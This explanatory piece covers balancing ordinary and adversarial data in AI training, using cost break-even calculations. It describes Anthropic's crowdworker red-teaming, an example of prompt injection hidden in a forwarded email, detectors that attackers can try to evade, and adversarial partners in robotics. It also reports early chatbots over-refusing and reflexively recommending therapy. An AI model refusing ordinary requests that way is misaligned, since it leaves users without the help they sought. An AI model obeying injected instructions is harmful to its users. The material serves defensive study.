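With 2% hostile messages and a tenfold cost, the two systems are equally good choices if B fails on about 30% of real attacks. B is worth choosing if at least two-fifths of its 25-point gain carries over to real attacks. In the experiments by Nie, Williams and colleagues, about three-quarters of a gain carried over to new writers, but very little of BERT's first-round gain carried over to later rounds. The company can't assume that either result will hold for its own systems, so it should have new people attack both before it decides.

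### How Anthropic combined helpers and attackers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early mixture in detail. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. The models are obsolete, but the conflict between cooperative and adversarial feedback is still instructive.

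Helpers asked for assistance with any text-based task. They were instructed to choose the more helpful and honest reply, and to consider whether it was "a thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help. Attackers, whose instructions were titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", were instructed to provoke obnoxious, offensive or harmful replies and to choose the more harmful of the two. In training, the reply that an attacker had rejected counted as the better one.

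The helpers supplied about 118,000 comparisons and the attackers about 44,000. Reward models trained on only one group's comparisons did much worse than chance on the other group's. If someone asks for a plan to rob a bank, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal, so a reward model trained only on the helpers' comparisons will tend to score the harmful reply higher.

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons at a time, varying the attackers' share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on mixtures learned to judge both the helpers' and the attackers' comparisons, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models. The researchers also tried giving the attackers' comparisons ten times as much weight. This reduced accuracy on the helpers' comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. It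 is therefore more important to choose the proportions carefully when the model is small.

A reward model that has learned to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness can still produce an unbalanced chatbot. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their chatbots recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They think this happened because "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and already scores very well on hostile prompts, while real help is harder to learn. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of ordinary prompts during reinforcement learning. A developer who uses RLHF therefore chooses two mixtures, one for the comparisons that train the reward model and one for the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

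The attackers' instructions contributed to the problem. Because attackers always continued from the more harmful reply, their conversations grew worse, and the data contained few good answers to hostile requests, such as answers that might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues recommend having attackers choose the best reply instead. But when they tried something similar, some workers were confused about having to provoke harm and then reward the least harmful reply, and made mistakes. A developer could give the two jobs to different people, much as Huang and colleagues paired an operator with an adversary.

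Crowdworkers' judgements suggest that the mixture worked. Chatbots trained on both kinds of feedback were far harder to provoke and much less harmful than those trained only for helpfulness, and they were still very helpful.

### Proportions and order

Most developers can't calculate the best proportions in advance, but they can train several candidates and compare the costs of their failures. Suppose the parcel company trains System C with fewer attacks than B, and it fails on 4.5% of ordinary messages and 20% of hostile ones. If 2% of messages are hostile and a hostile failure costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, C's failures in 100,000 messages cost as much as 8,410 ordinary failures, compared with 8,880 for B and 11,920 for A. C, the middle mixture, costs least because it avoids half of A's hostile failures while adding few ordinary ones.

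It usually makes sense to start with ordinary data, which gave better results in the early rounds of the ten-paragraph experiment. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a later Anthropic project that also started with helpers, training models only on people's helpfulness feedback before using AI feedback to make them harmless.

Later training can pursue both aims in the same task, as OpenAI did when it trained defenders against GPT-Red. For the parcel chatbot, a customer's message might include a forwarded email with hidden instructions, and the chatbot should ignore them and still find the parcel.

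A company that expects few attacks may be able to use a detector instead of changing the whole chatbot. Bai and colleagues measured how far a model's internal representation of a prompt was from its representations of ordinary requests. Their best detector trained without harmful examples ranked a random prompt from an attacker as stranger than a random prompt from a helper about 85% of the time. Adding ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. The parcel company could let A answer most messages and send suspicious ones to B. The detector would not stop everyone, because an attacker who knows about it can try to make a request look ordinary.

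### Rewarding people for what the learner learns

Developers can also change what they pay people for. Paying for each successful attack rewards people for finding failures, even ones the learner may learn little from. In *Mastering the Dungeon*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) instead rewarded workers for teaching the learner well. Workers competed with one another in the short term and pooled their examples in the long term, but nobody tried to make the learner fail.

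Each worker trained a dragon in a text adventure to follow written commands, such as walking to the forest and giving a troll a ring. Thirty workers took part in each of five rounds. In the main version, they had up to 40 minutes to write at least ten examples and could see whether the current model already handled each one. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each worker's examples, together with the shared data, and scored it mainly on the other workers' examples. The highest-scoring workers won a bonus. Everyone's examples then went into the shared data for the next round.

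This scoring discourages examples that are too easy or too hard. An easy example teaches the worker's own dragon nothing and raises rivals' scores. An impossible one may lower rivals' scores slightly, but it wastes part of the worker's own training data.

The final model carried out 41.8% of test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on ordinary examples that cost the same in total. Accuracy was 40.2% when Yang and colleagues limited competitors to ten examples each, and 38.6% when they also stopped showing workers the model's answers. More than half of the gain remained after both changes and may have come from the competition itself. It may also have come from experience, because many competitors returned for later rounds, while the people recruited to write the ordinary examples were new to the game.

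The model trained on ordinary examples was still slightly better on the simplest commands, which required one action. It was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the competitors' model. On commands that required four actions, it was right 9.4% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the competitors' model. By the same break-even calculation, if users gave only these two kinds of command and all errors were equally serious, the competitors' examples would be the better choice once more than about 11% of commands required four actions.

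### Attackers who wreck a shared task

Some systems work alongside a person, such as a robot that helps carry furniture. An unrestricted attacker can make such a system fail by refusing to cooperate. The learner gains nothing from this failure, because no action of its own could have finished the task.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe a problem they call self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In a version of their example, two robots carry a table through one of two doors. The robots score 1 if they choose the same door, 0 if they choose different doors and −1 if either drops the table. An adversary that aims only for the lowest score always drops the table.

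The researchers solve this by requiring the adversary to act in a way that would be best with at least one possible partner. Dropping the table is never best, so the adversary has to choose a door. The learner can then protect itself by choosing each door half the time, which gives it an average score of 0.5 whichever door the adversary picks.

This protection lowers performance when partners are predictable. If the people in a building use the left door 90% of the time, a robot that always goes left averages 0.9. Even a well-designed adversary can therefore make a system too cautious for its usual partners, so the developer still needs to know who those partners are.

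Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, applied two other restrictions in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together. They first trained a generative model to imitate simulated players who cooperated. They then froze this model, so the adversary could choose only among partners that it was able to imitate. The adversary also had to find partners with high *regret*:

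regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the learner

Suppose one partner stands in a corner and scores 0 with anyone, so its regret is 0. Another makes only tomato soup, and scores 100 with a copy of itself but 40 with the learner, so its regret is 60. The adversary chooses the tomato cook, and the learner can improve by adapting to it. When the researchers instead trained the adversary to minimize the score, it mostly chose unproductive partners, including one that stood still in a corner, and the learner performed worse.

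Forty people then played with the trained system and five others. In the more complex of two kitchens, the new system scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In the other, their scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the maximum. The experiment is evidence that training against adversarial programs can help a system work with ordinary human partners. It doesn't show how the system would perform with people who deliberately tried to disrupt the cooking.

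A developer can also measure sabotage directly. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes a test in which simulated partners have to meet at one of four points inside a bounded area. A partner that immediately leaves the area is sabotaging the task rather than preferring a different meeting point, so the researchers could count how often partners did this.

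Similarly, the developer can accept a human attack only if a competent person in the system's place could have handled it. For the parcel chatbot, giving the wrong order number and then correcting it would be a fair test, but typing random letters and complaining that no parcel was found would not. If real users are likely to sabotage a task, the developer can redefine success. For example, a robot carrying a table with someone who keeps dropping it could succeed by learning to stop without hurting anyone.

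### Between ordinary and hostile behaviour

The break-even formula divides people into ordinary and hostile, but some behaviour falls in between. A patient who flinches when a robot touches her may make the robot fail without meaning to. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to search for such cases.

In their simulation, a robot arm scratches an itch on a seated person's arm, and only the person knows where the itch is. The researchers first trained a robot that succeeded almost every time with one simulated person. They then trained other simulated people to maximise

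−R − λD

Here R is the robot's reward, and D measures how much the new person's movements differ from the original person's. When λ is 0, the new person does whatever reduces the reward most. When λ is large, the new person moves almost exactly like the original. At values in between, the new person moves fairly normally but still reduces the reward.

Each simulated person gets two scores from 0 to 1. The naturalness score is the share of the simulated person's movements that a classifier mistakes for the original person's. The harm score measures how badly the robot performs. The *natural-adversarial frontier* is the outer edge of a graph of these scores, made up of the people no one else can outscore on one measure without scoring lower on the other. If only very strange movements make a robot fail, harm drops quickly as naturalness rises, so the area under the frontier is small.

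To compare the search with real behaviour, the researchers had eight newcomers use two robots in virtual reality, and one researcher tried to make the robots fail. For both robots, the search found movements that were as natural as the people's movements but did more harm.

He et al. then selected some of the most harmful simulated people with naturalness scores between 0.2 and 0.8. They continued training the robot with the original person, using these adversarial partners 15% of the time. The area under the frontier fell from 0.630 to 0.473, and the robot still succeeded every time with ordinary partners. Two existing methods used more varied partners without searching for failures. The first reduced success with ordinary partners to 83% and the area to 0.584, while the second reduced success to 95% but increased the area to 0.668.

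The result shows that a modest share of adversarial partners can improve robustness without an obvious loss elsewhere, but not that 15% is the best share, because He and colleagues report no other rate. They also used the same search method to supply the training partners and to measure the improvement, so the gain against other attackers could be smaller. "Natural" here means similar to one simulated person, so a score of 0.6 doesn't measure how many real patients move that way, and a developer would have to watch patients to find out.

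### Testing on both kinds of input

The break-even point is only as accurate as the failure rates used to calculate it. The difference between systems on ordinary inputs is usually harder to measure than the difference on hostile ones, because it is smaller. Suppose the parcel company tests A and B on 1,000 ordinary messages each and finds 40 and 60 failures. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. At equal costs, this puts the break-even point between about 0.4% and 14%, too wide a range to be useful. With 10,000 messages each, the range narrows to between about 5% and 9%. Hostile tests can be smaller, since 200 attacks on each system would be enough to measure B's 25-point advantage to within about 8 points.

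The hostile test also has to be fair to both systems. If the company reuses attacks it kept because they fooled A, A will look worse than it is. New attackers should spend the same number of hours on each system, without knowing which is which. Their success rate can replace B's 15% in the formula. The ordinary test should include harmless messages that resemble attacks.

After release, the company can label a new random sample of messages each month and recalculate the costs. The share of hostile messages may fall if attackers lose interest in a system that resists them, or rise if they tell others about one that doesn't. If the share fell below 0.8% and the other figures stayed the same, A would become cheaper than B. If the failure rates had changed too, the company would have to repeat both tests before switching.
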